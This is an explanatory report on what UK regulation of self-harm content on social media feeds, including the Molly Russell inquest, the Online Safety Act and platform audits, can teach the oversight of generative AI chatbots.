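# What recommender-system self-harm regulation can and cannot teach generative AI oversight

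## How does ranking content differ from generating it?

A recommender system chooses and orders existing items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X. A generative AI system produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's input, and a chatbot is a generative AI system that users have conversations with. Both kinds of system can expose a child to self-harm content, meaning material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for self-injury or suicide.

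Britain designed its online safety rules mostly for feeds. The death of the schoolgirl Molly Russell in 2017 set off years of argument about what social media showed to children, and in 2023 Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. The Act places safety duties on search services and on user-to-user services, where one user can encounter what another has posted. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes under the Act and enforces it. Governments are now extending rules of this kind to chatbots, which many children already use. Ofcom's review of the evidence on online harm, *Children's Register of Risks* (2025), includes a June 2024 poll in which 54% of online children aged 8 to 15 in Britain said they had used a generative AI tool in the past year. How much of the older approach carries over depends a good deal on how feeds and chatbots work.

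### How a feed gets its order

A large platform cannot carefully score every post each time a user opens the app, so it first gathers candidates. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) describes two common ways of doing this. Where people mostly follow friends or chosen accounts, the candidates are those accounts' posts since the user last logged in, plus highly ranked items the user missed. Where the service also offers posts from strangers, the platform selects them with a version of its ranking model that is less accurate but takes less computing power.

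The system then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate. Ofcom describes two kinds of signal used in this prediction. The first is the post's own topic, tags, author or date. Posts score higher if they share these features with posts the user has already engaged with. The second is the behaviour of other users, which the system uses in a technique called collaborative filtering. In Ofcom's example, three people enjoy content about travel, cooking and cats. If one of them views something about mental health, the system becomes likely to recommend it to the other two. The system can therefore recommend harmful posts to a child because of another user's behaviour.

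The system generally puts the highest-scoring content at the top, sometimes after a second pass that adjusts the list. It then records how users respond, including likes, shares, comments and viewing time, and uses this in its next predictions. These signals are weak evidence of motive. Ofcom points out that a child may register as engaged by hovering over a post, leaving a negative comment or even reporting it.

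Companies have a commercial reason to predict engagement rather than, say, wellbeing. As the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University explains, they tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these metrics measure the attention companies can sell to advertisers.

A toy calculation shows how the loop can run away. The numbers are invented. Suppose 5% of a feed is depressive posts, and a vulnerable user engages with 30% of those and 10% of everything else. After each round, the system sets the share of depressive posts equal to their share of the engagement it has just recorded. In a feed of 1,000 posts, the 50 depressive ones bring 15 engagements and the other 950 bring 95. Depressive posts therefore account for 15 of 110 engagements, or about 14%, and that becomes their share of the next feed. If *s* is the current share, the rule is:

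next share = 0.3*s* ÷ (0.3*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*))

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive share of feed | 5% | 14% | 32% | 59% | 81% |

The odds of a post being depressive start at 1 to 19 and triple every round, because the user is three times as likely to engage with a depressive post as with any other. After four rounds, they are 81 to 19.

The user in this example ignores 70% of the depressive posts throughout, and the software never needs to identify them as depressive. Total engagement rises from 11% of posts to 26%, so a company tracking only engagement would think its product was improving. The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If the user engages with 15% of depressive posts instead of 30%, those posts make up 21% of the feed after four rounds. Real feeds also mix in new topics and run short of matching posts, and users get bored. Researchers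 therefore have to measure how much amplification actually occurs, meaning how much more of some kind of content a recommender system shows a user than they would see without personalisation.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

The language model behind a chatbot works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step:

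P(reply | conversation) = P(token 1 | conversation) × P(token 2 | conversation, token 1) × …

"The conversation" here normally means all the text so far, up to a length limit, including the model's own replies. The same question can therefore get quite different answers at the end of different conversations. Even repeating a question may produce a different answer, because the model samples each answer separately.

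A developer sets the probabilities by first training the model to predict text across an enormous collection of writing. The developer then shows pairs of possible answers to human judges, or to other models standing in for them, and adjusts the model so that the preferred kind of answer becomes more likely. If the judges prefer answers that are warm or that agree with the user, the model produces more of them. This somewhat resembles training a feed on engagement, since both use human reactions as the target. But preference training mostly happens before release and shapes the model for everyone, while a feed adjusts to each user as they scroll.

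Finally, the operator is the company that offers the chatbot to the public, and it may have licensed the model from someone else. It places its own instructions ahead of the conversation, usually where the user cannot see them. These might give the chatbot a name and a personality, or tell it what to do when somebody mentions suicide. The model conditions on these instructions as it does on the rest of the text, so they shift the probabilities of its replies, often substantially, but do not guarantee any particular reply.

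Rare failures matter more than they seem to under this arrangement. Suppose (again, invented numbers) that one in every thousand replies to a distressed user is harmful, and that each reply is independent of the last. Someone who receives 500 replies then has a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. In reality, the replies aren't independent, because a harmful reply affects every later reply in the conversation and what the user types next. A chatbot can thus have its own feedback loop within a conversation, without any retraining.

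### The two compared

| | Recommender feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the item exist before the user sees it? | Yes | No |
| Who wrote it? | Usually another user | A model, responding to the user under an operator's instructions |
| How many people see the same item? | A handful, or millions | Usually one |
| Where can the harm lie? | In a post, or in the volume and mix of posts | In a reply, or in the course of a conversation |
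| Who can observe it? | Many people can see a post; only the user and the platform see the whole feed | The user and the provider |

The fact that posts exist before a platform ranks them probably matters most for prevention. The platform can run a classifier over a post before anyone sees it, or block tags that Ofcom says are almost exclusively associated with harmful material. If it deletes the post, nobody else will see that copy. A chatbot provider has no existing set of replies to review. It can change the model's training or instructions, and check a reply before the user sees it. Deleting a bad reply afterwards does not make the model less likely to produce another.

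Authorship matters partly for reasons of fairness. Ofcom notes that people who share self-harm posts may be unwell themselves and looking for others in the same position. A moderator's decision therefore affects the author as well as the audience. A chatbot's reply has no such author, but responsibility for it is harder to assign because the developer, the operator and the user all helped shape the words.

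Moderators can protect every later viewer of a viral post with one decision. A chatbot may never repeat its exact wording, but the model can have a far larger audience than any post, and if it tends to answer distress badly, it will do so in many conversations. Checking a chatbot therefore means estimating how often it produces a given kind of reply.

Both ranking and generating content can cause cumulative harm, which comes from the volume or order of material even if no single item is harmful alone. Ofcom's example is a child who engages with eating disorder content and also receives a near-continuous stream of posts about diet, fitness and body image. Separate people wrote those posts, generally without this child in mind, whereas a chatbot responds to what the child has just disclosed. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* uses the term "emergent vulnerabilities"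 for weaknesses that arise through continuing interaction and that nobody can fully specify in advance. A provider that screens for vulnerable users only at sign-up would miss these vulnerabilities.

Anyone who sees a public post can report it, and a researcher can open an account posing as a teenager to see what the platform recommends. The ranking itself is less open, though the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues that its principles are simple even if companies keep some of the details secret. With a chatbot, a researcher can start a new conversation but cannot see other people's, and no friend or stranger will come across a worrying reply and report it.

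### Where the contrast blurs

Feeds now carry AI-generated posts. Once a user shares one, a platform can scan and rank it like any other existing item. Ofcom calls the Act technology neutral on this point, meaning that user-to-user services must treat harmful AI-generated content that users share the same way as harmful content from a person. Some services also let users build chatbot characters and publish them in a library for others to talk to. A user creates the character in advance, but the model generates each reply during the conversation.

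Search now combines ranking and generation too. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* covers both AI search chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries on Google's results pages. These tools find existing pages and then generate an answer from them. A harmful passage could come from a source page or be generated by the tool, and a summary could drop the warning that made a page safe.

Memory makes chatbots more like feeds. The Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) lists long-term memory and customisable personalities as common features of companion chatbots, which are designed or used for ongoing personal relationships. One common way to provide memory is to store notes about the user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. The operator then has a record of past behaviour that shapes what the user gets next, much like a feed's profile. If the operator also tunes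 the product to bring users back, it has the same incentive as a feed's operator.

Recommender systems can also use the technology behind chatbots. X released the code for its For You feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The May version from X (2026) combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts from elsewhere. It ranks them all with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, adapted from the company's Grok model. But the system still ranks posts that already exist. A regulator would therefore learn more from asking whether an item existed before the user arrived than from asking whether the service uses a language model.

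### What the law counts as harmful

Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines illegal content as content that amounts to a criminal offence covered by the Act. The Act's schedules list the most serious of these offences as "priority offences". Encouraging or assisting serious self-harm became a priority offence in December 2025, and Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) groups it with encouraging or assisting suicide as one kind of illegal harm. Section 59 allows for a bot's output to amount to an offence, but on a user-to-user service, only user-generated content can count as illegal content.

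Primary priority content is the legal but most harmful material, which services must prevent children of any age from encountering. Section 61 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lists pornography and content that encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide, deliberate self-injury or eating disorders. Text-only pornography is exempt, but text-only suicide and self-harm content is not, which matters for generative AI because its output is mostly text.

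Content encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is illegal only where there are reasonable grounds to infer that the encouragement was intentional. Under Ofcom's *Guidance on content harmful to children*, primary priority content requires no intent and can include material that merely romanticises or normalises self-harm. The test for primary priority content looks easier to apply to a chatbot, since it is unclear whose intention lies behind a sentence drawn from a probability distribution. Neither test applies to the chatbots that, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, fall outside the Act.

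The categories below these are priority content, such as bullying and serious violence, and a residual class called non-designated content. Ofcom has put material that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair in the residual class. Many of the depressive posts in the toy feed would probably belong there, if they met any legal definition.

### Why self-harm is hard to sort

Helpful material about self-harm often looks like harmful material. Ofcom does not want services to restrict children's access to genuine support, including discussion of healthy coping and accounts of lived experience that leave out methods. But it warns that a detailed recovery story can serve as instructions for a child in crisis, whatever the author intended. Other users may also flood a sincere recovery post with harmful comments. Communities adopt code words and deliberate misspellings that change quickly, so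 a harmful post can look harmless to outsiders.

Peer support makes the sorting even harder. One study that Ofcom cites, which did not focus on children, found emotional support and safety advice in the same online spaces as graphic posts, sometimes under the same hashtags. A recommender system that suggests similar content can easily lead someone from one to the other. Heavy removal, however, risks taking away the support too. Samaritans, the suicide prevention charity, told Ofcom that regulation should reduce harm while preserving the support and connection people find online, and complained that the regulator's guidance on illegal content lacked that nuance.

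If a post is borderline, a recommender system can leave it out and show something else, and the user will rarely notice. A chatbot has no neutral item to substitute when someone says they want to hurt themselves. Even a refusal is a reply, and the person receiving it may have just asked for help for the first time.

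## What did the Molly Russell inquest establish, and on what evidence?

In England and Wales, an inquest is a hearing in which a coroner establishes who died, and when, where and how. Nobody is on trial, and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 forbids coroners to word a conclusion so that it appears to settle civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. An inquest would be a poor way to settle either, because there is no claim to answer and lawyers may question witnesses but may not argue about the facts.

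To establish causation, a coroner must find that something more likely than not made a more than minimal contribution to the death. The contribution can be small. Other causes may have mattered far more, and the coroner need not find that the person would have lived without it. The cause can also be indirect. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) cites a 2023 Court of Appeal ruling that lets coroners look at what worsened a person's mental health, then ask whether those factors caused the death.

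### Five years to reach a conclusion

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in north London, died on 21 November 2017. The coroner, Andrew Walker, opened her inquest ten days later and concluded it on 30 September 2022. Walker wrote in his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* that she was flourishing at school and keen on the performing arts, but had become depressed, and that this worsened into a depressive illness. Her family had noticed she was quieter and more withdrawn in her last year. She told them she was all right, and she seemed brighter in her last couple of months.

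Getting data from the platforms was a large part of the difficulty. Leigh Day, the family's solicitors, state in *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) that Meta took until August 2022, less than a month before the inquest hearings started, to provide more than 1,200 Instagram posts that Molly had engaged with. These posts included some of the most distressing material in the case. Clean Up the Internet, a campaign group, notes that companies had avoided disclosure at some previous inquests, and that without disclosure in this one Walker might not have been able to reach his conclusion.

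Of the 16,300 Instagram posts Molly saved, shared or liked in her last six months, 2,100 related to depression, self-harm or suicide, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a daily account by the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family set up. Those 2,100 posts, the best-known figure from the inquest, were 13% of the total, or between 11 and 12 a day.

This figure counts the posts Molly responded to, not all the posts Instagram showed her. As with the toy feed described earlier, her 13% could come from a feed with a much smaller share of such posts. But she presumably saw many of them without responding, so the number she saw could be well above 2,100. The category is also broad, and many posts about depression would fall outside the Online Safety Act's definition of primary priority content.

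### What the companies said

Meta and Pinterest both sent witnesses, and both apologised for content Molly had seen. Judson Hoffman, Pinterest's head of community operations, admitted that the site was not safe when she used it and said he would not show the material she had viewed to his own children. He was also asked about emails in which Pinterest had recommended depression-themed posts to her. These emails are perhaps the clearest evidence in the case of a company sending such material unprompted, because nobody has to reconstruct a ranking algorithm to see what it sent.

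Elizabeth Lagone, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, conceded that two of the posts shown at the inquest broke Instagram's rules, but thought the vast majority of what Molly viewed was safe. She said that people should be able to express themselves and that such posts were often a cry for help. That is a serious argument about the person posting, but it is much less relevant to a depressed 14-year-old who comes across hundreds of these posts. The family's barrister, Oliver Sanders, asked why Instagram let children on at all when it allowed potentially harmful posts, and suggested that Meta could restrict the platform to adults.

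Walker also heard from an independent expert, the child psychiatrist Navin Venugopal, who said that viewing the material had left him unable to sleep properly for weeks. He thought it would certainly have affected Molly and made her feel more hopeless. This was a clinical judgement about one girl, and nobody could measure how she would have been without Instagram or Pinterest.

### What the coroner concluded

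Good Law Project reported that Walker decided it would not be safe to record a conclusion of suicide. He instead gave a narrative conclusion, which describes what happened rather than applying a standard label such as "suicide" or "accident". He found that an act of self-harm had caused Molly's death, at a time when both depression and "the negative effects of on-line content" were affecting her.

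Walker began by noting that some of the sites gave a child access to adult material. Their algorithms sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which the platforms "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". Some of the content romanticised self-harm or discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped, and some presented self-harm and suicide as the inevitable result of a condition nobody recovers from. Molly was already ill, and vulnerable because of her age. Walker therefore thought it likely that the material had harmed her mental health and contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

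The coroner made only a limited finding about algorithms. He wrote that the binge periods were likely to have had a negative effect "if involving this content", and his finding on causation covers the material Molly viewed, however she came to it. He did not work out how much of it she had searched for, how much came from accounts she followed and how much the platforms had recommended. Nor did he find that she would have lived if her feeds had worked differently. Her family said after the hearing that tech platforms had been "formally held responsible" for a child's death, but an inquest cannot hold anyone legally responsible.

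Unlike most platform research, the inquest drew on a real child's activity, and company executives had to answer questions about particular posts. But it concerned one death and had no comparison group of children who saw similar posts and came to no harm, or who found some comfort in them. It can therefore support the claim that such material contributed to a death, but not an estimate of how often this happens.

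### The recommendations and the replies

On 13 October 2022 Walker sent a prevention of future deaths report to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. Recipients have 56 days to say what they will do and by when, or to explain why they will do nothing (Leigh Day, *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action*, 2022). They do not have to follow the coroner's recommendations.

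None of the companies agreed to separate children from adults. Meta's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2022) instead listed its existing settings for teenagers, such as private accounts by default and a notification suggesting a new topic to those who had spent too long on one. Twitter's *Inquest touching upon the death of Molly Russell* (2023) argued against separation. Twitter wrote that some teenagers will always discuss their mental health on social media, and that adults on the same platform may be able to support them. The company had not formally participated in the inquest and had not seen the evidence.

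Snap (2022) stressed that Snapchat opens to a camera and has no unvetted feed. It wanted Apple and Google to check ages through their app stores, which would move much of the work to other companies. An Ofcom report of October 2026 later concluded that app stores could make more use of effective age checks, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, the law firm Reed Smith's running record of the Act.

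Pinterest's *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022) contains the most specific promises, five commitments that the company planned to carry out by the end of 2023. Pinterest would test automated ways of limiting depressive content for teenagers, for example by dropping the "more like this" prompt after a teenager viewed such a post. It would also hire an outside firm to test its moderation of self-harm content. The first promise addressed the sequence of posts as well as individual ones, and covered material that the law still treats only as a residual category. In October 2026, according to Reed Smith, Ofcom recommended making depression content a named category of priority content.

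The government cited the Online Safety Bill in answer to nearly every recommendation. But *Response from Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* (Donelan, 2022) records that ministers had introduced the bill in March 2022, months before the inquest hearings. The table therefore compares the recommendations with later law, but does not show that the report caused the law to change.

| Recommended for consideration | Replies in 2022 and 2023 | Law by late 2026 |
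|---|---|---|
| Separate platforms for adults and children | All four companies kept a single platform | No, though the government plans to ban under-16s from social media |
| Age verification before joining | New users gave a birth date; Meta wanted proof from teenagers who changed theirs to an adult one | Partly: services that allow primary priority content must check ages |
| Age-specific content | Meta and Twitter restricted some material for teenagers; Snap applied one standard from age 13; Pinterest showed teenagers the same content as adults | Yes |
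| Review of algorithms | Companies mostly described existing safeguards | Yes, through risk assessments and codes |
| Review of advertising | Meta limited the targeting of under-18s; Pinterest had stopped targeted adverts to them in the UK | Partly: influencers' promotional posts count as user content |
| Parental control and access | Meta and Snap offered supervision tools; Twitter offered a guide; Pinterest gave parents account data on request | No general duty to link accounts |
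| Retention of material a child viewed | The government did not mention it | Yes, after a death |
| An independent regulator | The government named Ofcom | Yes |

LBC's *Responses to coroner call to prevent future deaths 'underwhelming'* (2023) reported that Molly's father, Ian Russell, called the companies' replies "underwhelming and unsurprising". His complaint about "business as usual" fits the Meta, Snap and Twitter letters, which mostly list features that already existed, but it seems harsher on Pinterest.

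Data retention was easy to overlook because Walker mentioned it in his recommendations but not among the six numbered concerns that the government's letter went through in order. Parliament has since legislated on it twice.

### A later case

Julian "Jools" Sweeney died in April 2022, also aged 14. The final hearing of his inquest lasted less than half an hour. According to Doughty Street Chambers, a police officer had asked TikTok for data, but the company declined without a court order. She could not get one because she was not investigating an indictable offence. The coroner recorded that the family could not explain why he might have taken his own life.

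His mother, Ellen Roome, kept investigating, and in July 2026 the High Court ordered a fresh inquest. The judges cited insufficient inquiry and new evidence, some of it about his use of TikTok and other platforms. TikTok did not oppose her application. Other reasons for the order were unrelated to social media, and lawyers at Doughty Street warn against generalising from the case.

The order contains no finding that online material contributed to Jools's death, so it neither supports nor contradicts the Russell conclusion. But it does affect how to read other inquests, because when nobody obtained the social media data, the lack of a recorded role for social media is only weak evidence that it played no part.

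### Getting the data after a death

Coroners already had wide powers to demand evidence, but reforms since 2023 also let them go through Ofcom, which has its own powers over the companies. The Justice Gap's *Tech companies to allow access to data for child death inquests* reports that Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online, introduced the first of these reforms as an amendment to the Online Safety Bill. It became section 101 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Since 1 April 2024, a coroner investigating a child's death has been able to send Ofcom a formal notice, and Ofcom can then require a service to hand over information.

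The Chief Coroner's *Guidance No.46 Obtaining information regarding the use of online services* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) says Ofcom can ask what content the child encountered, what part algorithms played in bringing it to them, and how the child interacted with it, including whether they enlarged a post or paused on it. The 2,100 figure lacks these details. With them, a coroner could compare what a platform showed a child with what the child looked for, provided that the company still had the records.

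The second reform, in force since 30 September 2025, requires Ofcom to order services to preserve a child's data if a coroner names the child and the relevant services. The services must keep the data for a year, and coroners can extend this by up to six months at a time. The order cannot recover what a child or company has already deleted, and it may miss accounts that the family did not know about. The Chief Coroner warns that some companies delete data very quickly, and tells coroners to ask families about internet use early, even if they are unsure whether it matters.

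Coroners' use of these powers has been uneven. Ofcom's *Section 101 requests and section 163 of the Online Safety Act* (2026) records 119 preservation requests up to 29 May 2026, all of which services complied with. All the requests came from 18 coroners' districts, with 80 made in February and March and none in April or May. One investigation can involve several services, so the number of requests is not the number of deaths. Coroners made only 13 requests for the data itself over a longer period, starting in April 2024. The first four all concerned the same investigation, according to Ofcom's *Section 101 powers*.

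The third reform, known as Jools' Law after Roome's campaign, makes preserving data the default. Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires a senior coroner to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of the body of a child aged 5 to 17, unless the coroner has no duty to investigate or is satisfied that the child's internet use is irrelevant. Ofcom then issues orders to preserve the data, initially for six months. Bereaved families would no longer have to know that data might disappear, or ask anyone to save it. As of late July 2026, the duty on coroners had not yet come into force.

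### Do these powers reach chatbot logs?

The Ofcom powers mainly cover services regulated under the Act. According to Ofcom, the Act covers a chatbot that is a regulated service or part of one. It generally does not cover a standalone chatbot that neither searches the live internet nor lets users share its output with each other on the service. The Chief Coroner's guidance and section 247 do not mention chatbots, so the answers below are inferences from the scope of the law.

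| Power | Chatbot on a regulated service | Standalone chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Coroner's own demand for evidence | Yes | In principle, though enforcing it abroad is difficult |
| Ofcom's power to obtain data, 2024 | Probably | Probably not |
| Preservation orders, 2025 | Probably | Probably not |
| Automatic notification, 2026 | Probably, once in force | Probably not |

It is not entirely clear whether the preservation rules cover chatbot companies. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) says the regulator can send preservation orders to "certain others" as well as to the regulated services it must notify. The 2026 Act refers broadly to a child's use of "internet services", although the order that follows a coroner's notification is the same kind as before. When the UK Government announced in February 2026 that it would extend illegal content duties to more chatbots, it presented the preservation of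 children's data as a separate measure. A chatbot company could therefore gain duties about harmful replies without being covered by the preservation rules.

The gap matters because a chat log could be better evidence than anything Walker had from Instagram. It can show both sides of a conversation in order, so nobody has to guess from likes and saves what the child saw. To explain fully why the chatbot replied as it did, a coroner would also want the operator's instructions, any stored notes about the child, and a record of which model version was running that day. The company may change all three within weeks, and the child's phone is unlikely to hold copies.

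## Do recommender systems push self-harm content, and does seeing it cause harm?

The Russell inquest did not settle how much of the material Molly saw came from the platforms' recommendations, or how often such material harms anyone. Researchers study whether recommendation raises exposure by running test accounts, set up to look like users of a given age and interests, and recording what the platform shows them. They have to study real people to find out whether exposure leads to self-harm. The evidence that feeds raise exposure is now fairly strong, at least for users who show an interest in such material, but the evidence on whether exposure causes harm is patchier.

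### An account that had already shown an interest

The best-known British test is the Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design*, published in August 2025. The charity's researchers posed as a 15-year-old girl in the UK. From November 2024 to March 2025, they examined popular posts under hashtags linked to suicide, self-harm and depression, which also gave the platforms' recommender systems data on the account's interests. In May and June 2025, shortly before the Act's child safety duties took effect, they watched 342 videos recommended on TikTok's For You feed and 300 on Instagram Reels. They rated 96% of the TikTok videos and 97% of the Reels as likely to be harmful.

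That broad rating includes videos that glorify self-harm or refer to suicide methods, but also videos about intense misery, which the charity counts because they could do harm when seen in large amounts. The table compares the 2025 Reels with those in the Molly Rose Foundation's *Preventable yet pervasive* (2023). A video can appear in several rows.

| Recommended Reels that… | 2023 (100 videos) | 2025 (300 videos) |
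|---|---|---|
| promote or glorify suicide or self-harm | 13% | 8% |
| refer to suicide methods | 14% | 20% |
| refer to thoughts of suicide or self-harm | 55% | 44% |
| contain intense depression, misery or despair | 99% | 97% |
| fall into any of these groups | 99% | 97% |

Almost all of the headline figure comes from the depression row, which mostly covers material that falls into the law's residual category. The top row is much closer to the legal definition of primary priority content, and its 8% is still about one video in twelve in a feed shown to a 15-year-old.

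The comparison between years is weak. Two fewer harmful videos in 2023 would have made the totals identical, and none of the changes in the table is statistically significant at the 5% level. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, with extra restrictions for younger users, between the two studies, but these samples are too small to tell whether that helped.

TikTok and Meta rejected the 2025 findings. Galvin's *TikTok and Instagram accused of pushing suicide-related content to teens* reports that a TikTok spokesperson said the findings "don't reflect the real experience of people on our platform" and that the company proactively removes 99% of content that breaks its rules. Meta called the methodology limited and pointed to Teen Accounts. The Molly Rose Foundation had already acknowledged that it was not imitating a typical teenager, even one with these interests. It argues that the study tests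 the platforms' safeguards.

A safeguard needs to work for 15-year-olds who already watch such material, because they need it most. But the result doesn't show how many children have feeds like this one. TikTok's 99% figure doesn't settle that question either, because many of the videos probably broke no rule.

More seriously, the study had no comparison account. The videos also seem to come from one account on each platform, so 342 videos are much less informative than 342 users would be. The charity, which campaigns for stricter regulation, rated the videos itself.

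### Audits with comparison accounts

Amnesty International ran more than 30 automated TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, almost half of the videos shown to accounts set up to show an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful. This was roughly ten times the volume shown to accounts without that interest.

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), a more controlled experiment from the University of California, Los Angeles, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases expressing distress and half searched for help. Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day, while a language model classified which ones concerned mental health. One group of accounts watched those videos for an extra 25 seconds,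 another skipped them and lingered on everything else, and a passive group spent about the same time on every video.

All the accounts began with similar feeds. Over the week, mental health videos averaged about 45% of recommendations for the accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for those that skipped them and 16–20% for the passive ones. Because the researchers controlled each account's behavior, they can attribute the gap to viewing time. This is probably the cleanest public evidence that TikTok's feed amplifies these videos in response to small signals of interest.

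Searching for help instead of expressing distress made little difference to the amount of mental health content. It brought more supportive videos, but potentially harmful ones kept appearing, including some about suicide and self-harm.

The 45% is not directly comparable with the Molly Rose Foundation's 96%. It covers all mental health videos, many of them harmless or useful, and the accounts had a week's history instead of months. The language model was also only moderately good at spotting harmful videos, scoring about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed videos and false alarms. Every account had searched for mental health content, so nobody knows how much of it a new account would have seen without searching.

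A December 2026 investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, partly answers the complaint that researchers find self-harm content because they go looking for it. Its six TikTok accounts posed as 13-year-old boys and paused on or liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reported that self-harm content appeared within five minutes. About a quarter of the recommended videos broke TikTok's own rules, according to Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026). Six accounts is a small sample, but none of them had sought out self-harm content.

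Audits have produced conflicting results on whether registering with a child's age reduces exposure to harmful content. Jamie and colleagues cite one in which TikTok showed harmful content to youth and adult accounts at nearly the same rate. Another, summarised in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), found that accounts posing as 13-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram were shown harmful content sooner and more often than older users' accounts. Timing may explain some of the difference. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that, when researchers tried to repeat earlier work, the results reproduced poorly and dated quickly. It also warns that automated accounts often behave unlike people.

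### What the companies found in real feeds

Companies can avoid the problem of artificial behaviour because they have records of what real teenagers saw. Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year whether Instagram often made them feel bad about their bodies, then sampled the posts they had seen over three months. Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) made the study public. According to a Chinese-language summary by Duan Zhiheng (段智恆), eating disorder adjacent content made up 10.5% of what the 223 most affected teenagers saw, against 3.3% for the others.

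The study concerned body image, so it is only indirect evidence about self-harm. It shows that vulnerable teenagers' feeds differed from other teenagers' feeds in real use rather than in a researcher's simulation, but it doesn't show why. Meta's researchers said that some teenagers may have sought out the posts. They also said they had not proved that Instagram was making anyone feel worse, according to The Express Tribune's *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta*.

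Earlier Meta research relied more on teenagers' opinions. The Wall Street Journal (2021) revealed an internal presentation in which 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. This is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show which posts or features were responsible.

A confidential TikTok document, written in March 2023 and reported by Bloomberg, describes the feed of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"* (2026), TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke no rules, and almost 10% did break them. He saw about 540 videos a day, six times the median of 90 that *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit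 Youth Safety on TikTok* gives for users generally.

TikTok had developed a safeguard to break up clusters of such videos, but withheld it from 10% of US users, including Chase, as a comparison group. His parents sued the company for wrongful death. A judge dismissed the case, ruling that US law shielded TikTok from liability, and an appeal is pending. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. The review is strong evidence of what one vulnerable teenager saw, but it cannot show what would have happened with the safeguard on.

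### How many children see it

*Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) reported that about one in three English secondary pupils had seen self-harm content online in the past month. Most had not looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 European countries and found that 37% had encountered content about physically hurting oneself.

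Other surveys give very different numbers. A 2021 Meta survey shown in court found that 8.4% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had seen self-harm content in a single week, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. A Molly Rose Foundation survey reported by The Independent found a weekly figure of 68% among children with low wellbeing, but it also counted depression and eating disorder content and was not limited to Instagram. TikTok objected that the charity treated health and wellness content as inherently risky.

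Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in testimony quoted in Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). Such surveys can be unreliable, since children may forget posts or disagree about what counts. But even by Meta's much lower figure, about one young teenager in twelve saw self-harm content on one app in one week.

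### Why a correlation is not enough

Distressed people may look for self-harm content, so a link between seeing it and self-harming could arise even if the content had no effect. Imagine 1,000 teenagers, 100 of whom are distressed. Suppose 60% of the distressed teenagers and 20% of the others see self-harm content. Suppose 30% of the distressed teenagers and 5% of the others self-harm, whether or not they see it.

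In this invented example, 27 of the 240 teenagers who saw the content self-harm (11%), compared with 48 of the 760 who did not see it (6%). Seeing the content appears to almost double the risk, although it has no effect in the example.

Recommender systems make it harder to tell from a survey whether self-harm content causes harm. If a feed detects signs of distress in what someone watches and then shows them more of the same, distressed teenagers will see more self-harm content without searching for it. The difficulty grows as the feed gets better at identifying these teenagers.

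Meta and YouTube made a version of this argument in a California case brought by a young woman identified as KGM. Their lawyers argued that she had turned to the platforms to cope with existing difficulties (Associated Press, 2026). The jury found both companies negligent over addictive features, so the verdict does not settle whether seeing self-harm content causes harm.

Other differences between teenagers can account for much of the link between time on social media and self-harm. *A nationwide study on time spent on social media and self-harm* (Tørmoen, Myhre and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37,268 Norwegian pupils and found that those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had 2.74 times the odds of having self-harmed in the past year. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the figure fell to 1.49. The survey did not measure what pupils saw on social media. A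 November 2026 study of more than 10,000 young people, described in Children of the Digital Age's *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026), linked problematic viewing of short videos with self-injury, but it did not measure what they saw either.

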